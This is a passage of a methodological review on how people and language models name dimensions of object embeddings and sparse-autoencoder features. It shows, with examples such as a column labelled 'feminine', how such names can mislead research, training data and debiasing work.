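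For the test to be fair, rival labels should be about equally long, because a longer description gives raters more to go on. People also disagree about what "feminine" covers, which adds noise, so one should average over enough raters to make the groups comparable. A separate group of raters can test the bracketed word. If "feminine (stereotypical)" predicts the weights no better than "feminine", the bracketed word adds nothing to the description of the column, though it may still be useful as a disclaimer.

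In Hebart, Zheng and colleagues' earlier experiment, people placed objects on each dimension using example pictures instead of a label. Running that task alongside the label test would also provide a benchmark for how well people can do. If people do well with pictures and badly with "feminine", the column has a recognisable theme that the label doesn't describe. If they do badly with both, the column may have no single theme, and a better word won't help much.

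If two labels predict the weights about equally well, the column should get both names, as most of the other 65 did.

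## What goes wrong when the name is treated as a finding?

Researchers have copied labels from one embedding to another, cited them as evidence that AI models have human-like concepts, turned them into training text, and used them to choose which parts of a classifier to delete. These uses depend on the label being right, which few people check against the weights. So far there is more risk than documented harm. In the clearest measured case, programs that detect abusive language became more gender-biased after researchers switched off features on the advice of crowd workers. One group has trained models on the gendered THINGS labels, but nobody has shown that this made the models more biased.

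### Copying a label to a similar column

Mahner and colleagues gave each of their 68 human dimensions the label of the earlier dimension it correlated with best, using each label only once. If two new dimensions resemble "feminine", only one can have that name. The study they cite for the labels has 49 dimensions, and even the later table has only 66, so some of the 68 must have gone without a label of their own.

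A high correlation doesn't guarantee that the old label fits the new column. Suppose the old column gives 30 pieces of jewellery and ten pieces of women's clothing a weight of 1, and the rest of the 1,854 objects a weight of 0. The new column keeps the jewellery but replaces the clothing with ten trophies and picture frames. The two columns correlate at about 0.74, yet "feminine" is a reasonable name only for the old one.

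More generally, suppose the old and new columns correlate at $r$, and the old column correlates at $s$ with the property in its label. The new column's correlation with that property, $t$, can be anywhere in the range

$$rs-\sqrt{(1-r^2)(1-s^2)}\;\le\;t\;\le\;rs+\sqrt{(1-r^2)(1-s^2)}$$

If the label fits the old column well ($s=0.8$), this gives:

| Correlation between the columns | Possible correlation of the new column with the labelled property |
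|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.57 to 0.95 |
| 0.80 | 0.28 to 1.00 |
| 0.40 | −0.23 to 0.87 |

Both tables come from the same experiment, so the extremes are unlikely and Mahner and colleagues' matches are probably close. The danger is greater when someone copies a label from people to a machine. VGG-16's "animal" column, for example, included cages.

*Human alignment of neural network representations* (2022) also borrows its labels for 45 human dimensions and uses them to compare image models concept by concept. On an animal-related dimension, models trained on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, did worst, while models trained on images and text did well. The conclusion that some models represent animals better than others depends on the label being right, which it probably is for animals. The same procedure applied to a dimension labelled "feminine" would rank models by how well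 they represent femininity, but the evidence could be a set of triplets about jewellery.

### Names as evidence that models resemble people

In *Human-like object concept representations emerge naturally in multimodal large language models*, Du, Fu and colleagues (2024) gave the odd-one-out task to two now-superseded language models. ChatGPT-3.5 received descriptions of the objects, and Gemini Pro Vision 1.0 received photographs. Each model answered about 4.7 million triplets, and the researchers fitted a table to each set of answers with the method used for people. They chose to keep 66 dimensions per model to match the human 66, so the match is not a finding, although further dimensions added little.

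To name a dimension, ten of the paper's authors looked at its 12 top images and wrote labels of one or two words, and the lead authors then settled on a final one. They used photographs even for ChatGPT, which had never seen any. They also asked a newer Gemini model to describe nine images from each dimension. The two sets of labels often agree, but some of the disagreements are striking:

| Whose choices | Label from the researchers | Label from the newer Gemini |
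|---|---|---|
| Gemini | gorgeous/feminine | gifts/presents |
| Gemini | underwear/wearable | women's apparel/lingerie |
| ChatGPT | clothing | women's clothing |
| ChatGPT | fluffy-related/lightsome | fall/autumn |
| ChatGPT | disgusting/dirty | water infrastructure/urban utilities |
| Gemini | fine-grained pattern | raw materials/natural resources |

The researchers labelled one of Gemini's dimensions "feminine" and none of ChatGPT's. The newer Gemini's labels give each model a dimension of women's clothes, and describe the one the researchers called "feminine" as being about presents. Neither list has a masculine dimension. Someone asking whether these models organise objects by gender would get a different answer from each list, although the weights are the same. Du and colleagues attribute the mismatches to the newer model's limited ability to name dimensions. That may be true of "water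 infrastructure", but a disagreement about a label can't by itself show which labeller is wrong.

Labels copied between lists can also make two columns look more alike than they are. Du and colleagues label the human construction column "construction-/craftsman-related", as E and colleagues later did (Changde Du worked on both papers). One of Gemini's columns has the same label, while the newer Gemini called it "hand tools/tools". The shared label is weak evidence that the human and Gemini columns match. Anyone can check by computing the correlation between them from the weights that Du and colleagues released.

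Much of their case for likeness doesn't need names at all:

- Of the 66 dimensions, 31 of ChatGPT's and 42 of Gemini's correlated above 0.4 with a human dimension.
- They predicted brain activity in people looking at photographs. In one analysis ChatGPT's dimensions did about 60% as well as the human ones and Gemini's about 85%. In another, the figures were 90% and nearly 100%.
- They sorted objects into 18 categories, such as animals and tools, by each object's weights. The human table got 87.1% right, ChatGPT's 83.4% and Gemini's 78.3%.

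The tables also predicted 56.7% of ChatGPT's choices and 63.4% of Gemini's, compared with 33.3% for guessing. This shows only that the models' choices followed a pattern, which isn't evidence that they chose as humans do.

A correlation of 0.4 between two columns of 1,854 objects is far too high to be chance, so the models' choices do share structure with people's. But the columns have only 16% of their variance in common, which is too little to transfer a name safely from one to the other. Du and colleagues also count dimensions as shared when their correlation is 0.2 or higher, which requires only 4% of the variance to be in common.

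The researchers use the names to compare the models with people. They list "red", "white" and "black" as dimensions that only people have, and conclude that people rely more on appearance than the models do. They also treat people's ability to name the models' dimensions as evidence of human-like concepts. It gives some support, because dimensions aren't automatically nameable. When the researchers fitted dimensions to choices derived from random numbers, the results had no recognisable theme. Still, people can only name a dimension using concepts they already have. If ChatGPT grouped objects in some unfamiliar way that happened to put feathers and autumn leaves together, a rater would probably still write "fluffy" or "autumn".

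The measurements support a claim of partial similarity, but the names make the similarity sound greater. China Daily (2025) reported that scientists had "confirmed" that models can spontaneously develop human-like representations of object concepts. The Chinese Academy of Sciences (2025) published a more careful summary, which mentions the correlations with brain activity and the comparison of choices.

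The names also appear in philosophy. In *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis*, Ramidi and Scharp (2026) survey evidence that separately trained systems come to represent the world in similar ways. They describe the models' dimensions as highly interpretable and give "fine-grained pattern" as an example of a perceptual feature. The newer Gemini described this same column as raw materials, which isn't a perceptual feature. Their argument mostly rests on similarities between whole tables, so a wrong name would undermine this example but barely affect the argument. They also consider two more serious worries for their hypothesis, that the shared structure might come from the methods that produce embeddings or from conditions common to all human data.

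### A shift in a research field

In an older case, the claim depends much more heavily on the names. According to Hingmire and colleagues, Hall and colleagues fitted topics to research papers on language technology in 2008, labelled two of them "Classical MT" and "Statistical MT" (MT is machine translation), and on the basis of these labels claimed that the field had undergone a paradigm shift. They didn't explain how they had chosen the labels. These are the ten highest-weighted words:

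| Label | Top words |
|---|---|
| Classical MT | japanese, method, case, sentence, analysis, english, dictionary, figure, japan, word |
| Statistical MT | english, word, alignment, language, source, target, sentence, machine, bilingual, mt |

None of the words in the first row means "classical". "Japanese" comes first and "japan" ninth, so another rater might have named the topic "Japanese language processing". If that topic then shrank while the other grew, we would conclude that papers about Japanese had become a smaller share of the field. The two labels determine whether the same curves support a claim about methods or about languages.

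The claim is probably true, since statistical methods did displace older ones in machine translation. Hall and colleagues presumably knew this, which may be why they recognised the topics. If so, the labels already contain the conclusion that the topics were supposed to support. A better test would be to take papers whose methods someone had already classified and check whether the "Classical MT" topic was common in papers that used older methods.

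Hingmire and colleagues also object to the label "Categorial Grammar" for a topic whose top words include neither "categorial" nor "grammar". This objection is a little harsh, because the list includes "lambek", and the mathematician Joachim Lambek devised a well-known form of categorial grammar. An expert could infer the label from that word, though a rater without the background would most likely have written "logic".

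### Training a model on the names

Du and colleagues suggested that future models could learn from people's choices together with the dimensions behind them. E and colleagues did this with the 66 human dimensions. They argue that models should learn why people choose an object as well as which one they choose. But the workers never gave their reasons, so E and colleagues had to construct them. For a triplet like the necklace, the lipstick and the hammer, the procedure goes like this:

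1. They remove each dimension in turn and keep the one whose removal changes the predicted choice most, which is dimension 1 in the invented example.
2. They look up its label. Suppose it is "feminine (stereotypical)".
3. They give a language model, Qwen2.5-72B, the names of the objects, short descriptions of them and the label. It has to analyse the objects in terms of the label in at most 200 words, without forcing a connection.
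4. They train a vision-language model to produce this analysis and then the answer that people gave, "hammer".

The analysis might be that lipsticks and necklaces are traditionally associated with women and hammers are not. If the column really encodes decoration, the weights and the answer are still correct, but the model has learned a false reason for it. With the label "decorative", it would have learned the same answer from the same triplet without any mention of women. The bracketed "stereotypical" may not help, since a language model could treat it as a request to describe the stereotype.

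E and colleagues built 80,000 such samples. If all 66 dimensions came up equally often, each label would shape about 1,200 of them. The true number for "feminine" could be much higher or lower, and "masculine" probably comes up less often because its column has so little total weight.

Neither of the two published examples of finished analyses has a gendered label, but one still shows how a label can lead to a bad explanation. People had picked the corset as the odd one out from a corset, some bacon and a piggy bank, and the label was about food. According to the analysis, a piggy bank isn't food but could "symbolically represent savings that might be used to purchase food items", including bacon. The analysis leaves out a more obvious link, that bacon comes from pigs and a piggy bank is shaped like one.

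Such lapses were common. E and colleagues had another model, Kimi K3, grade a random sample of the analyses. It rated 93.37% as based on the assigned dimension, but only 73.11% as factually correct, 70.45% as logically valid and 54.73% as free of forced connections between object and label.

Training on these analyses nevertheless brought the models' choices closer to people's:

| Model | Step-by-step prompting | After training | Gain (points) |
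|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL 4B | 53.37% | 56.81% | 3.44 |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 52.28% | 56.99% | 4.71 |
| Qwen3-VL 30B | 55.38% | 56.21% | 0.83 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 56.63% | 59.29% | 2.66 |
| Gemma3 12B | 55.77% | 57.28% | 1.51 |

The test used 453,642 new triplets for the first three models and a sixth of them for the other two. The estimated ceiling is 68.74%. The gains are real but modest, and smallest for the largest model.

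It's less clear whether they come from the names. Some control experiments suggest that the content of the analyses matters. Training the 4B model on general step-by-step reasoning gave 47.57%, and training it on the bare label gave 42.81%, both worse than no training. Training Qwen2.5-VL on the choices alone gave 56.21%, slightly below its starting point. But E and colleagues didn't try the analyses with shuffled or renamed labels.

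Shuffling would reassign all the names, giving the "feminine" column the name "tubular", for instance. If the models improved just as much, the names would have contributed nothing. Renaming would change only "feminine (stereotypical)" to "decorative" and keep the other 65 labels. One could then compare accuracy on the triplets where that column matters most, and count how often each trained model's explanations mention women.

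Shuffling the labels would probably lower accuracy, because absurd reasons are hard to learn from. Renaming might not change accuracy, since both words fit a lipstick and a necklace. In that case, good accuracy would be no evidence for "feminine". When a second language model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, wrote the analyses, fewer were factually wrong or forced, but the trained 4B model scored 56.52%, about the same as before. Accuracy on this task is evidently a poor measure of how good the reasons are.

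The two language models' analyses were also very similar in meaning (83.39% on average). E and colleagues take this as a sign that different models reason similarly when they start from the same dimension. But both models had received the same label, so they would have agreed about as closely if the label had been wrong.

Explaining a choice by a single dimension can also misstate the reason for it. Du and colleagues describe a triplet in which ChatGPT's most important dimension was "protective". When they removed that dimension, the predicted choice stayed the same and "modern life-related" became most important. A training sample built from that triplet would have given "protective" as the reason for a choice that didn't depend on it. E and colleagues acknowledge that using only the top dimension simplifies how people judge similarity.

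E and colleagues also put the label into the prompt of the untrained 4B model and asked it to reason from that perspective. Accuracy fell from 53.37% to 49.01%, and was 52.70% when the prompt contained the whole list of 66 names. This test is much stronger evidence than the few examples from Du and colleagues in which a hint such as "red" led a model to the human choice.

The fall still isn't good evidence that the labels were wrong or misleading. The model often got stuck in a loop, listing things a rabbit is not until it ran out of space, and E and colleagues counted these cases as errors. If about 8% of answers failed this way and the rest were as accurate as before, the loops would explain the entire fall. The prompts with labels also required a stricter answer format than the ordinary prompt did.

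The documented problem is that many of the training texts contain poor reasons. A model trained on them might also apply gender stereotypes more often, in this task or elsewhere, but nobody has measured that risk. E and colleagues warn that their method could pass on people's stereotypes and advise others to audit the behavioural data first. But an audit of the workers' choices would miss a stereotype introduced by the label.

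### Deleting features by name

People can also use labels to decide what to remove from a model. *Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager et al., 2024) introduced SHIFT, a method in which a person inspects a classifier's features and removes the ones they judge irrelevant. The features come from a sparse autoencoder, a network that re-expresses another model's internal activity as many features, with only a few active at once.

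"Sparse Feature Circuits" describes a classifier trained on top of Pythia-70M, a very small language model, to tell professors from nurses by their biographies. In the training data every professor was a man and every nurse a woman, so the classifier could succeed by detecting gender. The researchers found 67 features that contributed to its decisions. For each, they looked at the texts that activated it most and at the words whose probability changed most when they removed it. They judged 55 irrelevant to the profession, including features that promote words associated with women, and set those 55 to zero.

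They then tested the classifier on equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses. "Matches gender" is the share of its answers that would be correct if the task were to guess gender, so 50% is ideal:

| Classifier | Profession correct | Matches gender | Worst of the four groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| After removing 55 features by judgement | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
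| The same, then retrained | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| After removing the 55 features that did most to predict gender | 88.5% | 54.3% | 62.9% |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

This result strongly supports human labels. On average, the judgements worked as well as a selection based on the true genders, and they worked better for the worst-off group. Marks and colleagues looked at what each feature did as well as what activated it. They also tested the outcome on data in which gender and profession were no longer linked, so badly wrong judgements would have shown up in the table.

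A wrong name does different harm depending on whether it leads a rater to remove a useful feature or keep a biased one. Suppose a feature responds to words about caring for patients. If a rater sees it in women's biographies, calls it "feminine" and removes it, the classifier loses information about who is a nurse and predicts professions less accurately. Now suppose a feature responds to "she" and "her", but its top texts all happen to be about nurses. If the rater calls it "nursing" and keeps it, the classifier goes on using gender and misjudges mostly male nurses and female professors. Retraining may repair the first mistake, but it could make the second worse, because gender still predicts the profession perfectly in the training data.

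Later studies mostly support the method. *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) finds the relevant features in a different way, but also picks out the gender-related ones by hand. Its classifier predicts professions with similar or slightly better accuracy than SHIFT's, and its predictions match gender close to 50% of the time. *Decoding Dark Matter* (2024) replaces the human judge with a search for the features that contribute most to predicting gender in balanced data, which also makes the classifier rely less on gender. This avoids the judge's bias but requires gender labels, which SHIFT was designed to do without.

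*Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks* (2024) automates SHIFT and turns it into a score for sparse autoencoders:

$$S=\frac{A_{\text{abl}}-A_{\text{base}}}{A_{\text{oracle}}-A_{\text{base}}}$$

Here $A_{\text{base}}$ is the original classifier's accuracy, $A_{\text{abl}}$ is its accuracy after the removal, and $A_{\text{oracle}}$ is the accuracy of a classifier trained on balanced data. With Marks and colleagues' numbers, the score is (88.5 − 61.9) / (93.0 − 61.9), or about 0.86, for both the human judgements and the selection by true gender. Yet the two differ by 13 points for the worst-off group, so an average is a poor way to find out which group a wrong label harms.

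Human judgements did cause measurable harm in an earlier study. *FIND* (2020) describes a method for correcting text classifiers in which crowd workers see a word cloud for each feature and say which class it suggests. The researchers disabled a feature if the majority didn't pick the class that the classifier used it for. This reduced gender bias on biographies without much loss of accuracy, but unexpectedly increased it on Waseem and Wikitoxic, two datasets used to train abusive-language detectors.

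The workers may have read the word clouds correctly. Many features responded to phrases that were both abusive and about one gender, so a worker could rightly say that such a feature suggested abuse and still leave the gender bias in the classifier. The researchers then asked one annotator to disable every feature that involved gender words, even those that also detected abuse. This removed 18 of the 30 features on average and reduced the bias in both collections, though one measure on Wikitoxic barely changed. They conclude that reducing bias while keeping a classifier's performance is very hard.

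## Do better procedures or language-model labellers reduce the bias?

The crowd workers in *FIND* could only say which class a word cloud suggested, so they had no way to point out the gender bias. Instructions and displays similarly limit how people name dimensions. Some procedures make a gendered name less likely or a wrong one easier to catch. Nobody seems to have measured how much any of them reduces gender bias, so most of the evidence is about naming in general.

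Fewer gendered names wouldn't always mean less bias, either, since some dimensions may really encode an association with women.

### What raters can say

In *Multidimensional Feature Tuning in Category Selective Areas of Human Visual Cortex*, 38 raters saw the 20 highest-scoring images for each dimension and had to name visible elements in a few concrete words. These instructions discourage abstract labels like "femininity", but they do less to prevent gendered associations, since "women's accessories" would still meet every requirement.

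The researchers then pooled the labels from all dimensions and used the image-and-text network CLIP to measure how well each label matched every image, giving more weight to high-scoring images. They also subtracted each label's average match across dimensions, which lowers the scores of vague labels that fit everything. Because this method doesn't count votes, it can choose a label that only one person thought of. The whole set of images affects the result.

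But the choice now depends on CLIP's own associations. *Vision-Language Models display a strong gender bias* (Konavoor, Dandekar and Panat, 2025) tested a model of this kind by comparing 220 photographs of faces with 150 phrases about jobs and activities, including domestic and technical work. If CLIP links women with kitchens, "women" will match a kitchen dimension better than it matches most others, and subtracting the average won't remove that advantage.

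For *Neural and behavioral signatures of the multidimensionality of manipulable object processing*, 43 raters named 15 dimensions by comparing the objects at the two ends of each. Twenty-three raters read the objects' names and 20 saw pictures, which guards against labels that depend on a particular photograph. The labels included contrasts like cleaning versus construction. The raters knew that this dimension concerned what the objects are for; without that hint, someone could have called it women's work versus men's work. The hint is useful if the dimension encodes only function, but if gender also influenced the similarity judgements, the hint would have discouraged raters from mentioning it. The raters were probably mostly women, since 305 of the 339 participants across the study's experiments were women.

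Researchers can also compare their name for a dimension with the names other people give it. Berman, Hout and colleagues (2014), in *The Perception of Naturalness Correlates with Low-Level Visual Features of Environmental Scenes*, had 20 people arrange photographs of parks on a screen so that similar ones lay close together. The main dimension seemed to the researchers to run from natural to built. They then showed posters of the arrangement, one for each of two sets of photographs, to 57 people who hadn't heard this interpretation and asked them for a word or phrase describing the difference between left and right.

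The most frequent words were "buildings" (10 times), "nature" (9) and "space" (8), and Berman and colleagues concluded that the newcomers saw the same thing they had. However, "paths", "pathways" and "path" together came up 20 times, more often than "nature" and "natural" combined (14). Counting "organic", "buildings" and "manmade" with "nature" and "natural" gives the natural-versus-built idea 32 mentions and puts it back in front. The most common idea therefore depends on which words the researchers group together, and they already favoured one interpretation.

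Their next step was more convincing. Another 14 people rated how natural each photograph was, without seeing the dimension, and their ratings correlated with the dimension at 0.84 in one set of photographs and 0.75 in the other (ignoring the sign, which is arbitrary). But nobody rated how prominent the paths were. Photographs with more paving probably look less natural, so ratings of paths might have correlated with the dimension nearly as strongly.

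| Design | What it guards against | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Concrete phrases for visible elements | Abstract names that go beyond the pictures | Associations that aren't visible, even if the dimension encodes them |
| Both ends, as pictures or words | Names that depend on one end or one set of photographs | The pressure to find a contrast, which may bring gender to mind |
| Newcomers check the researchers' name | The researchers' private expectations | Stereotypes that newcomers and researchers share |
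| Other people rate the named property | Names that don't fit the weights | Rival names that nobody rated |

### How a language model names a feature

Sparse autoencoders typically produce between 16,384 and 262,144 features, according to Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *DECODE*. That is far too many to name by hand, so researchers usually give the job to language models:

1. They run a large collection of texts through the model they are studying and record how strongly each feature responds.
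2. They show a language model some of the texts with strong responses and ask what these have in common. The answer becomes the label.
3. They give the label to a language model, sometimes the same one, along with texts that do and don't activate the feature, and ask it to tell them apart.

The usual score for the last step is the probability that the model ranks a random active text above a random inactive one, so guessing gets 0.5. This test is a version of predicting the weights from the label, and it can expose a stereotype if the inactive items are well chosen. Suppose a feature responds to ornaments and its label is "feminine". Random inactive items will mostly be things like bolts, buses and carrots, which are easy to reject. If five of 100 inactive items are plain things associated with women, such as hair dryers, wrongly accepting all five adds only five errors.

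*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes a harder test, which adds examples that activate a similar feature but not the one being labelled. Two language models also write labels and test each other's, though both could share a stereotype. Kim and colleagues, who compare labels from three models, warn that agreement between the models may reflect shared biases.

The type of test also affects which labels score well. *Semantic Regexes* (2025) explains that tests that use a label to tell active items from inactive ones favour labels that are slightly too broad, since these cover every active item. Another test penalises broad labels by having a model write new examples from the label and checking whether they activate the feature. If a feature responds only to jewellery, the label "feminine" could do well on the first test but badly on the second, because the model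 would also write about dresses and perfume.

Researchers can also show the labeller more than the top items. In *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), the labelling prompt includes documents from every level of activation and some that don't activate the feature.

### When the prompt suggests the answer

Alfasi, Rzezak and Schechter (2026), in *Monosemanticity in Recommender Systems*, looked for readable features in a recommender for Amazon's fashion products. They learned 20 numbers for each product from customers' ratings and used a sparse autoencoder to turn these into 50 features. They gave Claude Opus 4.5 the names and catalogue categories of the top 25 products for each feature.

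Claude's task was to name a broad theme, and the prompt included five examples: "Women's shoes", "Men's clothing", "Jewelry", "Kids apparel" and "Accessories". Claude could answer "No clear concept" only if it found no stable theme. If a theme resembled an earlier one, Claude had to add a subtype, as in "Women's apparel - dresses/skirts".

A feature might respond to sandals, with women's sandals making up 15 of its 25 top products. The label "Sandals" would fit all 25 products and "Women's shoes" only 15, but "Women's shoes" is the first example in the prompt. A model that follows the examples may choose it and wrongly label the feature as gendered.

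The catalogue also sorts products by gender, so a "women's" label may just repeat the category, which would make it more factual than calling a necklace "feminine". The autoencoder never saw the categories, so if a feature's top products are all for women, something in customers' behaviour separated them from the rest. But the feature might represent dresses and lingerie rather than women's products in general.

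On the basis of Claude's labels, Alfasi and colleagues picked out six features associated with women's products and called them a gender-sensitive axis. They then changed the strength of these features and compared the top 50 recommendations for 50 users:

| Strength of the six features | Women's products | Men's products |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 53% | 31% |
| Increased by half | 54% | 30% |
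| Reduced by half | 52% | 32% |

In a list of 50 products, one percentage point is half a product. The shifts go in the expected direction, but Alfasi and colleagues don't report a comparison with six other features, so it's hard to say how much these features matter. Weakening them mainly reduced specific categories, such as bras, lingerie and flats. The researchers suggest that the features encode particular kinds of women's clothing rather than a global gender label. That description fits the results better than "gender axis" does.

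Alfasi and colleagues acknowledge that Claude may be biased and that fashion products are strongly organised by gender. To separate the prompt's influence from the catalogue's, researchers could run the labelling four times, once for each combination of examples (the originals or neutral ones such as "Sandals" and "Winter coats") and product data (with words like "women's" left in or taken out). Gendered labels came from the prompt if they become much rarer when only the examples change, and from the catalogue if they become rarer only when the words are removed.

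*Gender Bias in Vision-Language In-Context Learning* (2026) applies a similar idea to models that describe pictures. The prompt contains example captions with gender words, such as "woman" or "man", followed by a new picture to caption. In a related question-answering test, the researchers change "man" to "person" in the new question so the model can't just copy the gender.

Prompts can also discourage gendered labels. *Retrieval is Enough* (2026) prompts a model to find features that reveal whether a user is male or female, and to accept only strong and explicit signs, such as pronouns and gendered titles. This rule would exclude a feature that responds to jewellery, but it would also exclude one that responds to nursing, even if another model were using nursing to guess gender.

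### Naming images for seven dollars

*ConceptScope* (Choi, Lim and colleagues, 2025) used a sparse autoencoder to look for biases in collections of photographs. It discarded about 90% of the autoencoder's features as uninformative or mixed, then had GPT-4o name the remaining 3,103 for about $7 in total. It prompted GPT-4o for the shared concept in two or three clear, specific words, without giving any example labels.

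GPT-4o saw only the top five images for each feature, but the researchers masked the parts of each image that the feature didn't respond to. If a feature responds to necklaces and its top images all show women wearing them, the mask should hide most of each woman and leave the necklace. This makes GPT-4o less likely to choose a gendered name just because the images show women, although the masks are coarse. GPT-4o may still associate the necklace itself with women.

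To check the names, Choi and colleagues had another model, LLaVA-NeXT, label the same images and measured how similar the two sets of labels were in meaning. The average similarity was 0.75 on one measure and 0.86 on another, where 1 means identical. But the second measure can give high scores to different descriptions, such as 0.81 for "textured" and "knitted fringe". The check also measures agreement between the models, so a stereotype they share would raise the score. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) points out that getting the same result again doesn't establish that a description is right.

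Choi and colleagues don't use the names when they calculate which features are biases, so a wrong name can change only how readers interpret the result. For example, one reported bias links pictures of bridegrooms to "East Asian cultural" contexts, and the claim that this link involves culture depends on the name being accurate.

### Are model-written names accurate?

Model-written names are informative, but individual ones can be wrong or too general. *Do VLAs Know They Will Fail?* (2026) tested descriptions of features in models that control robots. The descriptions predicted when features would be active with an average score of 0.76. They beat descriptions shuffled between features in 11 of 12 cases, by 0.17 on average. One description scored 0.42, worse than guessing. Another scored 0.97, but shuffled descriptions scored 0.92 for the same feature, so it was accurate without being specific.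 The paper sensibly treats each description as a hypothesis. The label "feminine" could also be accurate without being specific if "decorative" or "jewellery" predicts the weights equally well.

Agreement between language models and human judges varies widely. In *Less is Enough* (2026), human annotators confirmed 84% to 86% of the features that GPT-4o-mini had picked as relevant to a task. In *Sparse Autoencoders Map Brain-LLM Alignment onto Cortical Semantic Topography* (2026), annotators reclassified 11% of the features that GPT-4 had called semantic. Agreement was much lower in *Mechanistic Knobs in LLMs* (2026), where a Qwen model and three psychologists independently judged 723 candidate features. The model kept 286 and the psychologists kept 138, with 103 in common. The model found about 75% of the features the psychologists accepted, but they rejected 64% of the ones it kept.

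The tasks differ, which could explain much of the gap. Another possible reason is that a model's answer influences the people checking it. Kim and colleagues observed something like this when three experts reviewed labels for a sparse autoencoder. One read the models' labels before looking at the texts. For a feature labelled "missing", this expert searched for that idea, found few matches and rejected the label, but later noticed phrases such as "citation omitted" and accepted it. The same expert similarly reversed two other decisions. The two experts who looked at the texts first showed no such effect. Three reversals by one person are weak evidence, but showing raters the items before any label takes no extra work.

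The experts were also better at recognising features without a coherent pattern. They identified 67% to 87% of these, whereas labelling by scores alone accepted 58% of them as well explained. The experts also accepted fewer of the good features, 55% to 75% compared with 84% for the scores. One author decided the reference answers with help from Claude Opus 4.8, so these figures depend partly on that person's standards. Each of the three experts inspected fewer than 170 features or pairs, and a program extended their decisions, rather unreliably, to the rest of the 16,384 features. By this method, between 45% and 51% of all the features were judged well explained.

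A label can be accurate without describing anything the model has learned. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on language models whose weights they had replaced with random numbers. In many settings, the labels for these models' features scored about as well as those for trained models. Features of the random models tended to respond to one or a few words. A feature that responds only to "she" could correctly be labelled "female pronoun" in a model that has learned nothing about gender. Heap and colleagues recommend routinely comparing results with those from random models.

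None of these studies tests whether models give gendered names more or less often than people do, and no other published study seems to either. The closest comparison is Du and colleagues' two lists, but the researchers and the newer Gemini disagreed about gendered names for only three dimensions, too few to show which labeller relies on gender more.

A proper comparison would give people and models the same items and instructions, include dimensions associated with men as well as women, and test the resulting names against the weights. Newer models may well write more accurate labels than the models in these studies. But they still learn from human text, and Bailey and colleagues found that words for people in such text lie closer to words for men than to words for women. Better accuracy therefore wouldn't necessarily remove a stereotype that is common in the text.

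### A good label can still offend

Hosseiny Marani, Levine and Baumer (2022), in *One Rating to Rule Them All?*, studied how people judge existing labels. They used 299 raters and 60 topics from news articles, blogs by parents of autistic children and a 19th-century writer's diaries. Each rater read five excerpts on one topic, described their theme in their own words, and then rated labels from four computer programs on 15 criteria, such as "sensible" and "offensive".

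The researchers used factor analysis to find which ratings rose and fell together. Two factors emerged, which they named "Suitable" and "Objectionable". A loading near 1 means that a criterion closely follows a factor, and one near 0 means that it is almost unrelated:

| Criterion | Suitable | Objectionable |
|---|---|---|
| Sensible | 0.91 | 0.00 |
| Meaningful | 0.89 | 0.08 |
| Expected | 0.89 | 0.09 |
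| Offensive | 0.06 | 0.78 |
| Biased | −0.01 | 0.77 |

People therefore didn't treat "offensive" as the opposite of "sensible". The method forces the two factors to be uncorrelated, but Hosseiny Marani and colleagues chose it because the factors had been only weakly correlated beforehand. The raters also found the diary labels more objectionable than the news article labels, but about equally suitable. Asking only whether a label was the best choice gave nearly the same results as the "Suitable" factor, so a single question about quality would have missed the objections.

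Raters' characteristics, such as education, race and familiarity with the material, explained 24% of the variation in "Objectionable" ratings but under 6% in "Suitable" ones. Raters of colour scored labels about nine points higher on "Objectionable", on a scale from 1 to 100. Some of these differences may reflect how people use rating scales, since married people gave higher ratings on both factors for no obvious reason. Still, asking a small group of similar raters is a poor way to find out whether a label will offend.

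Rating a label as "suitable" measures how well it seems to fit, not whether it is correct. If a column encodes what people associate with women, including ovens and hair dryers, "feminine" is accurate, though some readers may find it offensive. "Household items" would be bland, and wrong if the column also contains lipsticks. If the column encodes decoration instead, changing "feminine" to "feminine (stereotypical)" may make the label less objectionable without making it correct.

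### What to report with a name

A short record would let readers judge a name for themselves. In this example, the identifier refers to the real "feminine" column, but the raters and results are invented:

| What to report | Example |
|---|---|
| Neutral identifier | THINGS, 66-column table, column 28 (counting from 0) |
| All proposed labels, with counts | feminine 14, jewellery 11, decorative 9, shiny 6 |
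| Who the raters were | 40 people recruited online, 21 women and 19 men, from three countries |
| What they saw | 30 photographs from the top, middle and bottom of the column, with no suggested labels |
| Rival labels tested | Correlation with the weights of unseen objects: decorative 0.61, jewellery 0.48, feminine 0.35 |
| Name used in the paper | Column 28, "decorative" |

Researchers should take the counts before anyone merges or deletes labels, and note what those edits changed. If one researcher named every column, the record should give that person's name. If a language model did, the record should give the exact version and the full prompt, including any example labels. Researchers could also ask a varied group of people how objectionable the chosen name is, but they should keep those answers separate from the test against the weights.

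The identifier should stay beside the name in figures, tables and any text used to train another model. If "decorative" turns out to be wrong, people can find every result that used column 28 and replace the word without changing the numbers.
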